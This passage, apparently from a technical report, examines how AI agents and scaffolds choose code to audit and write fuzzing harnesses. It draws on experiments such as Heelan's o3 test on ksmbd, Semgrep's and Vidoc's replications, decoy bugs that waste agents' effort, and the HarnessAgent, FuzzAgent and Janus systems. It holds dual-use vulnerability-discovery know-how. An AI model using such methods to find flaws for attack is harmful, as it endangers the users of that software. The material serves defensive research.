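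Edits to the source are the hardest of these to judge. Changing the names of OpenCV's constants in hed was harmless, and a ban on all edits would have made the agent fail on a project it could build. But if an agent replaced libswatch's run decoder with an empty function to silence a compiler error, it would remove the code the researcher wanted to test. A reviewer can read a short list of changes in a few minutes. If the agent has rewritten large parts of the project, it is safer to reject the build, because a crash might come from the agent's own code and a run without crashes would be weak evidence about the original.

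## Choosing which code to audit

Once a project compiles, the researcher has to decide which parts to study. This was the agent's weakest step in the invented example above. Several experiments show how results change when a model receives more or less code, but in most of them a person who already knew where the bug was had picked the file or function.

### Projects, components and functions

People make this choice at three scales. A team auditing image software might pick libswatch from a list of libraries, then pick its file-reading code over its colour tables, and finally start with the run decoder.

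For whole projects, Google Cloud's *Vulnerability management with AI* advises companies to assess the risk to their systems before scanning the code with AI, and calls internet-facing systems the most vulnerable. Without priorities, a company can get more findings than its staff can sort. The choice of project can also greatly affect the number of bugs found, as it did for the Cyber Command teams.

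Exposure to untrusted input matters at every scale, because an attacker can't use a flaw that no outside input reaches. Privileges matter because a flaw does more damage in code with more control over the machine. For example, ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, takes requests from the network, and a memory error in it could give an attacker control of the whole system.

Past bugs are a useful guide because developers often repeat a mistake in nearby code. Claude found the Ghostscript bug by looking for places that an earlier fix had missed. A scan of the whole FreeBSD kernel, described below, found a new bug in the same authentication code where Mythos Preview had found one.

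Complexity is harder to use as a criterion for choosing code, because complicated code gives developers more chances to make mistakes but is also harder for a model to follow. So the files most likely to contain bugs may not be the ones where a particular agent is most likely to find them.

Code that nobody has tested may still contain bugs that are easy to find. OGHarn, for example, found more than a third of its new bugs in libraries that had no harness before. Code that has been tested for years is still worth auditing, though. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, one of the most heavily fuzzed projects.

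### Who chooses in four scaffolds

In the Mythos Preview scaffold, people choose the project and the model does the rest, starting with the file ratings from 1 to 5 described earlier. Files that handle user authentication can also get a 5. The scaffold then starts a separate agent on each file, in order from highest-rated to lowest. According to Carlini and colleagues, giving each agent a different file makes it less likely that hundreds of them will find the same bug. At the end, another agent reads each bug report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

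Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, has a person check the plan before the search begins. Its tool is called the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, though this report would call it a scaffold. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes the stages. An agent first maps the codebase, works out what kind of software it is and marks parts to skip, such as test directories. A person then reviews the threat model, an account of what an attacker might try and where. Other agents read every remaining file to find where user input enters. For each entry point, an agent collects related code from elsewhere, such as permission checks, and further agents then suggest possible flaws.

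The review comes at a sensible point because, if the mapping agent wrongly marked a directory as test code, no later agent would read that directory and the final results would not reveal the mistake.

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, uses agents to map the code. In its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a reconnaissance agent reads the repository from the top down and sends a subagent to each subsystem. Together they write a document covering the build commands, entry points, likely attack surface and trust boundaries (where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one). The reconnaissance agent also writes the first list of tasks. Each task pairs one type of attack with a hint about where to look, and about fifty agents typically work on these tasks at once.

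Cloudflare's engineers adopted this design after trying a general coding agent. They estimate that one session on a repository of 100,000 lines usefully covers about 0.1% of the attack surface before the agent's memory is full. They also found that agents drift towards types of attack that have already worked for them. To counter this, agents report areas they have examined only briefly, and the scaffold puts those areas back on the list.

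Quarkslab, a French security company, keeps a researcher involved throughout. *From AI Agents to RCE* (Lair, 2026) describes the company's work on FreeRDP, a program for controlling another computer remotely. The first step, before analysis, is to build a searchable graph of the code, do reconnaissance and slice the code, which generally means keeping only the code that affects, or depends on, a chosen point in the program. Agents then propose leads, and the researcher validates them and decides which deserve more time. The part of FreeRDP that interested Lair had no fuzz harness, so a system built for the AIxCC final would have had nothing to run.

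| Team | Project | Component | File or function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People | Model, through its file ratings | Model rates the files; the scaffold assigns one agent to each |
| Mandiant | People | Agent proposes what to skip; a person reviews it | Agents find the entry points |
| Cloudflare | People | Reconnaissance agents | Agents, guided by the task list |
| Quarkslab | People | Agents propose; a researcher decides | Agents propose; a researcher decides |

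People also influence the choices in the agents' columns by writing the prompts. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that the company's scaffold still uses, almost unchanged, the attack scenarios and bug types from an audit prompt its engineers refined on a single repository.

### Heelan's test on ksmbd

Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, measured what happens when a model has to search more code. He had found a use-after-free bug in ksmbd by hand and tested whether OpenAI's o3 could find it too. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory after freeing it. This one occurred while a client was logging in.

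Heelan first gave o3 the code that handles login requests and the functions it calls, to a call depth of three. He added the code that reads requests from the network and passes them to the right handler, for a total of about 3,300 lines. In the prompt, he described ksmbd and told the model to look for use-after-free bugs. The model couldn't run the code or open other files.

In 100 runs, o3 found the bug 8 times. Heelan also counts 66 runs in which it reported no bug and 28 false reports. The three figures add up to 102, so some runs may have produced more than one report. He then gave it the code for every type of request, about 12,000 lines, and it found the same bug once in 100 runs.

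With so few successes, the size of the drop is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3 or 4 percent of the time. The model seems to have lost most of its successes because it was given nearly four times as much code.

The drop also increases the number of tokens read per success. The small selection had about 27,000 tokens and led to 8 successes in 100 runs, so o3 read about 340,000 tokens for each success. With the large selection of 100,000 tokens, it read about 10 million. Going through the request handlers one at a time would therefore take fewer tokens than submitting them all together, unless ksmbd had more than about 30 handlers of similar size. A tool could do this without being told which handler contained the bug.

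Heelan chose the code with this kind of tool in mind. He wanted a rule that software could follow, so he avoided picking out individual functions. But he set the depth at three because the known bug required that much code, and he named the type of bug in the prompt. An automated tool would have neither piece of information, so 8 percent probably overestimates its chance of success in one run over the right handler.

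The larger selection had an advantage too. While reading its results, Heelan noticed a report of a similar bug that he hadn't known about, in the code that handles logging off. The smaller selection improved the odds of finding the bug he was looking for, but it didn't include the logoff handler, so it would have missed this one.

### Small models and Mythos Preview's bugs

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, ran a similar test after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving smaller, cheaper models the relevant code for two of the bugs that Anthropic had publicised. One was in FreeBSD's code for authenticating network requests, where a function copied data from a packet into a buffer without checking that it fit. The prompt included the function, a description of its role and the fact that the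 length came from the packet. All eight models reported the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

The other bug was in OpenBSD's networking code. It depends on what happens when sequence numbers grow so large that they wrap around to the start. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole bug, and another came close.

Fort concludes that a well-designed scaffold matters more than the model. Once the search has been narrowed to the right function, cheap models can do much of the analysis. He acknowledges that his models received the right code from the start and calls their results an upper bound on what they would do in an unaided scan. But he argues that scaffolds such as AISLE's and Anthropic's produce the same kind of narrow context automatically.

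A scaffold that narrows the search to single functions will also give the model thousands of functions with nothing wrong in them, and the model has to avoid reporting vulnerabilities in those. After the article appeared, Chase Brower pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in FreeBSD's function after the fix. Fort then tested the fixed version and added the results. Of six models with three runs each, three reported a vulnerability every time, and only one never did. For the three that always reported one, correctly flagging the faulty version is very little evidence that they could distinguish it from other code.

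*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the prompt for the OpenBSD bug told the models to consider how two comparison macros behave when sequence numbers wrap around. This hint practically gives away the hardest part of the bug, but most of the models still missed it.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested the effect of location more directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models either the whole file containing each bug or just the faulty function, with eight runs per model. The table covers three of the models and counts runs in which the main finding named the right function and explained at least part of how the bug works.

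| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Semgrep concludes that no model correctly found either bug when given a whole file. That is slightly too harsh, because two of GPT-5.4's runs were partly correct. Opus 4.6 named the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after reporting something else. When the prompt contains only one function, naming it is no achievement, so the explanation is the more meaningful part of the test. Gemini recognised the overflow in the isolated FreeBSD function every time but left out the detail that the scoring required.

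Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* shows that software can do some of this narrowing. Vidoc, another company that sells AI security tools, told its agents which file contained the bug but not which function. The model under test first split the file into sections, 42 in FreeBSD's case, and a separate agent then examined each one and could look up code in other files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD bug in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug in all three, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

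Opus 4.6 had no successes on the whole OpenBSD file in Semgrep's test but succeeded three out of three times in Vidoc's. Vidoc's smaller sections probably helped, but its agents also had tools and different prompts, and the two companies graded differently. GPT-5.4 did better in Semgrep's function-only test than in Vidoc's test, so the two companies' results are only roughly comparable.

Together, these tests suggest that a scaffold given the right file can find the right function without a person's help by examining every section. They don't show how it would find the right file in a whole operating system, because in both tests someone had already chosen the file.

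### Suspects that lead nowhere

An agent that chooses the wrong code also loses time it could have spent elsewhere. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this lost time in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* by adding fake bugs to real projects. They present the fake bugs as a defence against attackers, but their experiment also gives evidence about how agents divide their effort.

In 300 open-ended searches, an agent running the model Qwen3.8-Flash flagged an average of 32 possible bugs per run. It started checking 24 of them and abandoned 63 percent of those checks, finishing about nine. Checking a possible bug took about eleven times as long as flagging it.

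The researchers then built decoys that look dangerous but cannot cause harm. Each copies the pattern of a real vulnerability, in which outside input appears to reach a risky operation, but just before that operation is a condition that no input can satisfy. A simple version would require a whole number whose square ends in 7, which is impossible because squares end only in 0, 1, 4, 5, 6 or 9. Zhang and colleagues used a much harder version, based on the remainder after dividing a square by the product of two very large primes. The defender knows the primes and can prove that the condition is impossible, but an agent that sees only their product has no practical way to do so.

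The experiment ran five models in Claude Code on 70 test cases from 33 OSS-Fuzz projects, with five decoys in each. Every run had a limit of three hours and 300 rounds. The models found 38.7 to 60.4 percent fewer real bugs than they did in the same projects without decoys. They used 30.6 to 51.5 percent of their output tokens on decoys, and the models that used the largest share had the largest drops in real bugs found.

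Extra code alone doesn't explain the loss. One variant replaced the decoys with harmless code that didn't resemble a vulnerability. Qwen3.8-Flash spent more tokens on this code than on some of the weaker decoys, but lost fewer bugs. Reading an irrelevant function hurt its bug-finding much less than trying to prove that a suspicious one was dangerous.

Warning Qwen3.8-Flash in the prompt about possible decoys helped only partly; it still found 37.2 percent fewer bugs with decoys than without them. The warning also lowered its results on projects without decoys, probably because the model became too quick to dismiss real bugs.

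These percentages don't show how much an agent loses by picking the wrong file in an ordinary project. The researchers designed the decoys to be attractive and almost impossible to rule out, while in normal code an obvious length check rules out many false leads. They also counted crash signatures rather than distinct bugs. The experiment does show that discovery depends on which suspicions an agent chooses to check. The agent makes that choice after any file rating, and a better rating would only partly improve it.

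### Measuring how good a ranking is

None of these experiments tests whether a model can pick the right files out of a whole project. Carlini and colleagues describe their scaffold without saying what share of the confirmed bugs came from files rated 5, so their description doesn't show how much the ratings helped.

An evaluator compares the share of confirmed bugs in the top-rated files with the share of the code in those files. Suppose a project has 1,000 files of equal length and 20 confirmed bugs, and the model gives 100 files the top rating. If those files contain 12 of the bugs, they hold 60 percent of the bugs in 10 percent of the code, six times as many as 100 randomly chosen files would contain on average.

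Real data could easily make a ranking look better than it is. If agents start with the top-rated files and run out of money before reaching the rest, every confirmed bug will come from a top-rated file, even if the ratings are worthless. To test the ratings, the evaluator also needs to search a random sample of low-rated files with the same effort.

Long files create another problem. They tend to contain more bugs, so a model that rated long files highly would seem to do well, even though those files also take longer to read. Sorting the files by length, or searching for functions that read from the network, would give a simple baseline for the model to beat.

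A test of target selection can use known bugs instead of a new search, if they became public after the model's training ended. But many OSS-Fuzz bugs are in parsers, so a model that rates parsers highly would do well even if it overlooked other kinds of dangerous code.

Until someone has such a figure for a particular agent, comparing success rates with and without help gives a rough idea of how much knowing the bug's location matters. Without the help, GPT-4.1's success rate on CyberGym was 37 percent of its rate with it. In Semgrep's FreeBSD test, GPT-5.4 succeeded a quarter as often when given the whole file instead of the function, and in Heelan's test, o3 succeeded an eighth as often with the larger selection of code. Each ratio comes from a different kind of help and a small number of successes. Semgrep's and Heelan's tests also start from code that already contains the bug, so success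 could fall further when an agent starts from a bare repository.

### Reading everything instead

A ranking is most useful when nobody can afford to examine all the code. As models get cheaper, a scaffold could skip the ranking and read every file. In *System Over Model*, Fort tried this with nano-analyzer, a small program built around GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. For each file, the model writes a short security briefing, looks for bugs with the briefing as context, and then reviews its own findings several times. It can search the rest of the code for text but can't run anything.

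AISLE first checked that the scanner could find the FreeBSD bug in its original file of 1,653 lines. GPT-5.4-nano succeeded in two of three runs and the full GPT-5.4 in all three. AISLE then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, which took ten hours. The company spent less than $100 in total on this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel, and all its tests of different models.

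The scan left hundreds of findings. AISLE sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with stronger coding assistants and human reviewers. Several were real, according to Fort. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another, a memory error that had apparently been in the code for about 26 years.

However, a cheap model reads each file only superficially. Fort writes that the scanner would probably miss many of the complex bugs that AISLE's full system has found, and that it reliably detected only a handful of the company's 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. More thorough methods still cost too much to use on every file. The table uses published costs to estimate the price of covering 35,000 files once. All the figures are upper limits.

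| Method | Cost per file or run | Cost for 35,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| nano-analyzer with GPT-5.4-nano | $0.003 | $100 |
| Mythos Preview scaffold, average over 1,000 OpenBSD runs | $20 | $700,000 |
| Vidoc's review in sections | $30 | $1,050,000 |

At Mythos Preview's price in April 2026, using a ranking to safely rule out nine-tenths of the files would have saved up to $630,000. If the price fell a hundredfold, one run on every file would cost at most $7,000, and many companies could afford to skip the ranking.

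Scanning every file once can still miss bugs. Cloudflare reports that a single run of its early audit prompt found only about half the bugs that several runs found together, and tended to find the simpler ones. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 files of FreeBSD's networking code, and neither model's first run reported the known bug. One of the models, Gemma, then found it in all 17 repeat scans of the file containing it. Its first miss was bad luck, and stopping after one run would have wrongly ruled the file out.

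Once reading code takes little effort, most of the effort goes into checking false alarms. Gemma's first run left 30 findings that the scanner marked as valid. clearbluejar checked all of them against the source and found one real defect, which wasn't the known bug. At the same number of findings per file, 35,000 files would produce 21,000 findings, although Fort's scan with a different model left only hundreds.

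Even when scanning is free, ranking files first can raise the share of alarms that are real. Suppose, as an invented example, that 35 of the 35,000 files contain a bug, and the scanner flags two-thirds of the faulty files and 2 percent of the others. It would flag about 23 faulty files and 699 sound ones, so only about 3 percent of the alarms would be real. If a ranking put 21 of the faulty files in the top tenth and the scanner read only that tenth, it would flag 14 faulty files and about 70 sound ones. About 17 percent of the alarms would then be real, but the scanner would miss about nine faulty files that a full scan would flag. The benefit would be smaller if top-rated code also produced more false alarms, which seems likely because parsers are full of operations that look dangerous.

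Filtering the findings afterwards can have much the same effect. clearbluejar had the same model trace each finding back to an entry point and reject it if an attacker couldn't reach the code or control the relevant value. This filter cut Gemma's 30 findings to five. It kept the known FreeBSD bug in all five trials, but one bug isn't enough to show how often it would reject a real one.

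## Choosing a function to fuzz and writing its harness

An agent that looks for bugs by reading can open any file in the project, but a fuzzer runs only the code that its harness reaches. Whoever chooses the function that the harness calls therefore also decides which bugs the fuzzer can find.

### What the writer has to work out

A harness writer has to decide which function to call, what to initialise first, how to turn the fuzzer's bytes into valid arguments, and what to free afterwards. These decisions were all easy with libswatch.

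Yang and colleagues describe a harder case in BIND 9, a DNS server. Its function `dns_message_parse` expects the raw bytes inside a structure, which the harness has to set up with `isc_buffer_init`. A model that hadn't been shown `isc_buffer_init` made up its own function, `create_buffer_mock`, which wrote to a field the structure doesn't have. The model also ended the harness with two outdated clean-up calls. Older generators respond to such errors by looking up the functions named in the compiler's messages. Here the source code had no useful entry for any of those functions, so the lookup couldn't lead the model to the right one.

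A harness can also compile, run and call the right function but still miss much of the code behind it. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzAgent*, give an example from the compression library zlib. Its function `deflate` can write a gzip file with an optional header, and the header can carry extra data. A model wrote a harness that prepared a compression stream and called `deflate` without ever setting a header, so the program always skipped the code for the extra data. Changing the input couldn't help, because only another function call can set the header. The missing part looks roughly like this:

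```c
1  deflateInit2(&s, 6, Z_DEFLATED, MAX_WBITS + 16, 8, Z_DEFAULT_STRATEGY);
2  deflateSetHeader(&s, &header);
3  deflate(&s, Z_FINISH);
4  deflateEnd(&s);
```

Here `s` is the stream and `header` is the optional header, which the harness has already filled with some of the fuzzer's bytes. Line 1 prepares the stream, and `MAX_WBITS + 16` selects the gzip format. Line 2 attaches the header, line 3 compresses the data, and line 4 frees the stream. The harness has to build the header before passing it in, make all four calls in this order on the same stream, and keep the header in memory until `deflate` has finished.

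Lyu and colleagues measured how much such details matter. For each of 20 libraries, a model wrote ten harnesses with a procedure for working out these requirements and ten without it. Every harness had to compile and call three randomly chosen functions, so counting the harnesses that compiled would not have shown a difference between the two groups. After five hours of fuzzing, the harnesses written with the procedure had covered an average of 4,585 branches (possible outcomes of decisions in the code), compared with 2,248 for the others.

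### A bug that the existing harness couldn't reach

*FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a Unicode library that converts text from UTF-16 to UTF-8. The library's OSS-Fuzz harness called the standard conversion function, which always allocates a large enough output buffer. The harness never called a variant with a name ending in `_safe`, which takes an output buffer and its size from the caller. This variant wrote some of its output before checking how much room was left, so it could overflow a small buffer.

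FuzzingBrain V2 is the successor to the FuzzingBrain system from the AIxCC final. One of its agents gave the `_safe` functions high priority because functions meant to add safety often hide unusual cases. The system then generated a harness that supplied very small buffers, and it confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes. The maintainers fixed the bug within a week.

A reproduction task based on this bug would supply the new harness, and with it the main insight behind the discovery, which was to test the `_safe` variant with a small buffer.

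FuzzingBrain V2 normally starts from existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. For each one, an agent divides the reachable code into up to five features, such as PNG chunk parsing, and other agents examine the functions behind each feature. With a budget of about $200 per project, the system found 41 bugs in 19 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of them when the paper appeared. (The paper's abstract instead gives 29 bugs in 12 projects.) Sheng and colleagues don't report how many of the bugs needed a new harness.

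The system also found 36 of the 40 planted C and C++ bugs from the AIxCC final. In that test, it received the correct harness and sanitizer for each bug, so the result doesn't measure its ability to choose a function.

### Scores and coverage as guides to the next function

Some systems choose their functions before running anything. HarnessAgent, Yang and colleagues' improved generator, can have a model score every function in a project for its relevance to security. It keeps those that score at least 7, up to 300 per project. As with Mythos Preview's file ratings, nobody knows what the scoring missed unless someone also tests a sample of the low-scoring functions.

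Lyu and colleagues' FuzzAgent uses the results of earlier fuzzing to choose which functions to call next. It first tries to call as many of the library's public functions as possible, grouping related functions in one harness. Once its harnesses have called 90 percent of them, or three rounds in a row bring no progress, it looks for the largest block of code that hasn't run and works backwards to find which public functions could reach it.

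FuzzAgent used this method to find the gap in the zlib harness. A simple list of tested functions would have missed the gap because it would have marked `deflate` as tested. Coverage shows which code the fuzzer hasn't executed, but that code isn't necessarily faulty. A model's score could in principle help locate the bugs, and a system could use both.

### From a chosen function to a working harness

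Most generators based on language models follow much the same loop:

1. Select a function.
2. Gather context, such as its declaration, the header files it needs and code that already calls it.
3. Have the model draft a harness.
4. Compile the harness with the project.
5. If that fails, give the model the error messages and have it repair the code.
6. Run the harness for 30 to 60 seconds and look for immediate crashes, which usually come from the harness itself.
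7. Measure coverage to see whether fuzzing reaches new code.

A failure at step 6 or 7 also sends the model back to repair the harness. The loop ends when the harness passes or the attempts run out.

Examples of existing calls are the most useful context for a model writing a harness. Yang and colleagues tested four models on 85 functions from OSS-Fuzz projects. With little more than the function's declaration, the models succeeded on between 42 and 50 functions. With header files and examples of code that calls the function, they succeeded on between 57 and 67. The function's own source code helped much less, probably because it doesn't show how a caller should prepare the arguments. A function that nothing else in the project calls is therefore harder to test, because there are no example calls to give the model.

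Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen, from 2024, was one of the early systems to use this loop. It gets its context from Fuzz Introspector, a tool that analyses OSS-Fuzz projects, and uses seven fixed rules to decide what information to give the model after a compiler error. HarnessAgent instead lets the model look up the code it needs during both drafting and repair. For example, the model can look up which functions create or destroy a given structure, the information missing in the BIND case.

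Yang and colleagues compared the generators on one function from each of 65 C and 178 C++ projects, using GPT-5 mini. The table gives success rates in percent. LLM4FDG is an earlier research system. The plain model received HarnessAgent's loop and error messages but no other context.

| Generator | C, first attempt | C, within three | C++, first attempt | C++, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
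| SHERPA | 16.9 | 18.5 | 23.6 | 24.7 |
| OSS-Fuzz-Gen | 46.2 | 55.4 | 38.8 | 54.5 |
| Plain model in the loop | 46.2 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 55.1 |
| LLM4FDG | 55.4 | 69.2 | 51.7 | 64.0 |
| HarnessAgent | 72.3 | 87.7 | 60.7 | 81.5 |

OSS-Fuzz-Gen did no better than the plain model. This may be more because models have improved since 2024 than because its rules had little value originally, and the comparison comes from the makers of a competing system. As a baseline, the plain model succeeded on more than half of these functions with only compiler errors and a few retries.

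The retries also show that some functions are much harder than others. If each attempt at a C function had an independent 72.3 percent chance of success, HarnessAgent would succeed on about 98 percent of the functions within three attempts. It actually succeeded on 87.7 percent, so when the first attempt at a function fails, the next is much more likely than average to fail too.

HarnessAgent needs a working OSS-Fuzz build with at least one harness. The build script is set up for the existing harnesses, so a new one that needs different headers or libraries may fail to compile. To avoid rewriting the script, HarnessAgent temporarily replaces an existing harness with its own. If that fails, it tries replacing the project's other harnesses. It then looks for missing folders and libraries before asking the model to change the code. Without this step, HarnessAgent's success rate fell by 6 to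 8 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also excluded build failures from the test set. They started with 336 projects and removed those whose containers or harnesses wouldn't build, along with functions that were unsuitable for other reasons.

### 952 functions in c-ares

Yang and colleagues then ran HarnessAgent on recent releases of 11 libraries, including c-ares, which programs use to look up internet addresses. An analysis tool found 952 functions in the c-ares source code. The model gave 118 of them a score of at least 7, and HarnessAgent wrote successful harnesses for 103 of those. Fuzzing each harness for an hour produced two crash reports. One was a memory leak, which the maintainers have fixed, and the other was a false alarm.

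HarnessAgent succeeded on 87 percent of the functions it tried, but these were only 11 percent of the functions in the library. Some of the other 849 probably ran anyway, because the tested functions call them. The experiment doesn't show how many bugs they contain.

| Library | Functions | Selected | Successful harnesses | Real bugs | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-ares | 952 | 118 | 103 | 1 | 1 |
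| liblouis (braille translation) | 508 | 137 | 130 | 4 | 1 |
| libpcap (network capture) | 561 | 81 | 73 | 0 | 9 |
| libaom (video) | 6,017 | 300 | 218 | 0 | 1 |
| All 11 libraries | 18,549 | 2,261 | 1,854 | 15 | 43 |

Across all 11 libraries, the system produced about 124 successful harnesses for each real bug it found. A system can therefore have a high success rate at writing harnesses and still find very few bugs per harness. In well-tested libraries like these, most functions presumably have no bug that an hour of fuzzing can find.

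In the main comparison, HarnessAgent's model fees averaged about 22 cents per successful function, against about 6 cents for OSS-Fuzz-Gen. At that price, 1,854 harnesses would cost about $400, or $27 for each of the 15 real bugs found. Fuzzing with them also took 1,854 hours of computing time, and someone had to sort the real bugs from 43 false reports, most of which came from harnesses that misused the library.

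### Starting from source code alone

FuzzAgent begins with a library's source code and no build script or harness. One agent works out how to build the library and compiles separate versions for fuzzing, sanitizers and coverage measurement. Others collect sample inputs and dictionaries, which are lists of keywords and special values that the fuzzer can insert into its inputs. Another agent then writes the first harness.

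Lyu and colleagues tested it on 20 C and C++ libraries, from the small JSON parser cJSON to OpenSSL and OpenCV. In five rounds of 24 hours per library, it completed the whole process every time without human help. Model fees averaged $3.17 per library.

To measure how much work this saved, four PhD students set up the competing systems from the same starting point. Preparing a new library took them about five hours on average for OSS-Fuzz-Gen and between eight and twelve for three other generators. These figures include writing build scripts, collecting sample inputs and configuring each system, so they overstate the time for the build alone. They are still some of the few measurements of the work required before a generator can write anything.

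FuzzAgent's perfect completion rate shows that it can prepare well-known libraries without a person's help, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar projects. All 20 libraries already had OSS-Fuzz harnesses, which served as a baseline, so working build scripts for them were public. The building agent can search the web for instructions when the source code doesn't give it enough information. An obscure library from Build-Bench's random sample would be a much harder test.

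FuzzAgent's harnesses covered 45 percent more branches in total than the existing OSS-Fuzz ones and covered more on 19 of the 20 libraries. The exception was OpenSSL, where the OSS-Fuzz harnesses covered about twice as many. FuzzAgent also found 102 new bugs, and maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them.

Of those bugs, 21 were in libaom and 28 in libvpx, another video library. HarnessAgent had written 461 successful harnesses for the same two libraries and found no bugs. The two systems used different models and versions of the code, and they may have counted different kinds of fault as bugs. But FuzzAgent also fuzzed for much longer than an hour, combined several functions in each harness and used coverage to decide what to write next. Those differences could affect the number of bugs found far more than the share of individual functions for which a system can write a harness.

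Results also vary considerably each time a model writes a new set of harnesses. For curl, the standard deviation of FuzzAgent's coverage was about 30 percent of the average across five sets, but under 2 percent across repeated fuzzing of the same set. Harness writing was the larger source of variation for all three generators that Lyu and colleagues checked. One of them, PromeFuzz, had reported 22 percent more coverage than PromptFuzz after a single round of harness writing. Over five rounds, it had 5 percent less, a reversal that repeating only the fuzzing would not have revealed.

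### Built harnesses that don't run

*Janus* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) starts without even the source code. Android apps are usually written in Java or Kotlin, but many also use compiled C or C++ libraries, and the app package contains no source code or documentation for these libraries. Janus first decompiles both parts of the app into a readable form, then looks at how the app calls the library.

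In one app, the function `nativeProcess` returns an error unless the app has already called `nativeInit`, which it does elsewhere in the program. `nativeProcess` also takes an object that must contain a second object. A harness that skips `nativeInit` or leaves out the inner object will still compile, but `nativeProcess` will return before doing any real work.

Janus therefore works out the sequence of earlier calls and builds each argument piece by piece. It counts a harness as running only if it reaches the chosen function and covers more of that function's code as the inputs change. Zhang and colleagues tested Janus on 44 popular apps with 21,386 library functions that Java code could call. They left out 13,933 functions because they found no calls to them in the apps, so Janus had an example to follow for every function it tried.

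Of the remaining 7,453 functions, Janus built harnesses for 7,257, and 6,094 of those (84.0 percent) ran. A full pass over the apps cost $1,293 in model fees, or about 21 cents per running harness. When the researchers allowed up to two hours for each failed harness, another 637 worked, so the original time limit accounts for more than half of the failures at this stage.

The researchers then removed one part of Janus at a time and left the model to do that part its own way. Without the procedure for finding earlier calls, Janus built 10.4 percent fewer harnesses, and the share that ran fell from 84.0 to 52.3 percent. Together, the two losses would reduce the number of running harnesses from 6,094 to about 3,400, a drop of 44 percent, most of which an evaluation that checked only compilation would have missed.

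Janus built 32 percent fewer harnesses without its code search tool. Without its procedure for constructing arguments, it built only 5.7 percent fewer, but average coverage fell from 16.9 to 9.4 percent because many inputs failed the library's first checks.

Even when most harnesses build, few may run. On 20 apps that phone makers preinstall, Janus built harnesses for 8,053 of 9,327 functions, but only 27.0 percent of the built harnesses ran. Many of the functions need the manufacturer's own services or hardware, which the emulator doesn't have. Janus also rejected harnesses for functions so simple that changing the input can't reach new code, though those harnesses may have worked correctly. The harnesses that ran still led to six confirmed vulnerabilities.

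### An ordinary coding agent

Before building Janus, Zhang and colleagues gave the same kind of task to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. The agent had decompilers, an Android emulator and no spending limit. For ten apps with 1,450 library functions, it produced 45 harnesses that built and 13 that ran, all for simple functions with basic arguments. It lost track of the decompiled code and its own earlier findings, and used fields and constructors that didn't exist. It also treated a run without a crash as a success. The open-source agent OpenCode, with the model GLM-5, produced no harness that built.

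The models did much better inside Janus's workflow. On five other apps with 225 functions, Opus 4.5 built 104 harnesses, of which 93 ran, and GLM-5 built 99, of which 84 ran. The samples are small and cover different apps, but the choice of apps is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

However, the ordinary agent's test measured persistence as well as skill. Its prompt asked for harnesses for a whole app, which had 145 functions on average. Janus worked on one function at a time, with up to 30 minutes for each, and kept a record of verified pieces. A user who asked Claude Code for a single harness and required proof that it reached the function might get a much better result. Newer models may also keep track of long tasks better than Opus 4.5 did.

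Open-source libraries are easier for a model without special tools. In the comparison above, plain GPT-5 mini succeeded on 60 percent of the C functions within three attempts, but the surrounding program chose the function, compiled the harness in a working OSS-Fuzz build and reported failures to the model. SHERPA left more of that work to OpenAI's Codex agent and succeeded on only 18.5 percent. An evaluation of harness writing therefore has to state whether the model or a script compiles and checks each draft, because such a script can raise the score considerably without giving the model any information about the library.

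## Checking that a harness is valid

Most of HarnessAgent's 43 false reports came from harnesses that the system had counted as successful. A sanitizer report shows that a program misused memory, but not whether the bug is in the library or the harness.

### Crashes that reveal nothing about the library

A harness may break the library's rules of use. Suppose a libswatch image keeps using the caller's bytes until `swatch_free`, but the harness frees those bytes right after `swatch_read`. AddressSanitizer will report a use-after-free inside the run decoder. The report also gives the line in the harness that freed the memory.

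The harness can also crash in its own code. If it reads `data[0]` to choose an option without checking that the input has any bytes, an empty input will crash it. A reviewer can spot this quickly because the stack trace begins in `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput` and not in a libswatch function.

Some harnesses call a function in a way that no outsider could. libswatch might have an internal function that returns the colour at a given position in the palette. It doesn't check the position because all its callers do. A harness that passes it position 9,000 for a palette of 16 colours will cause an out-of-bounds read, and the trace will look like that of a real bug. The reviewer has to read the callers to see that each one rejects such a position.

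A harness may also never run the code it is supposed to test. If a model can't get `swatch_decode` to link, it might write a stand-in with the same name and crash that instead. The trace would show the right function name, but the line number would be from the harness file. HarnessAgent, built by Yang and colleagues, rejects any harness that defines a function with the target's name. That rule would miss a stand-in for a helper function, such as the invented buffer function in the BIND example.

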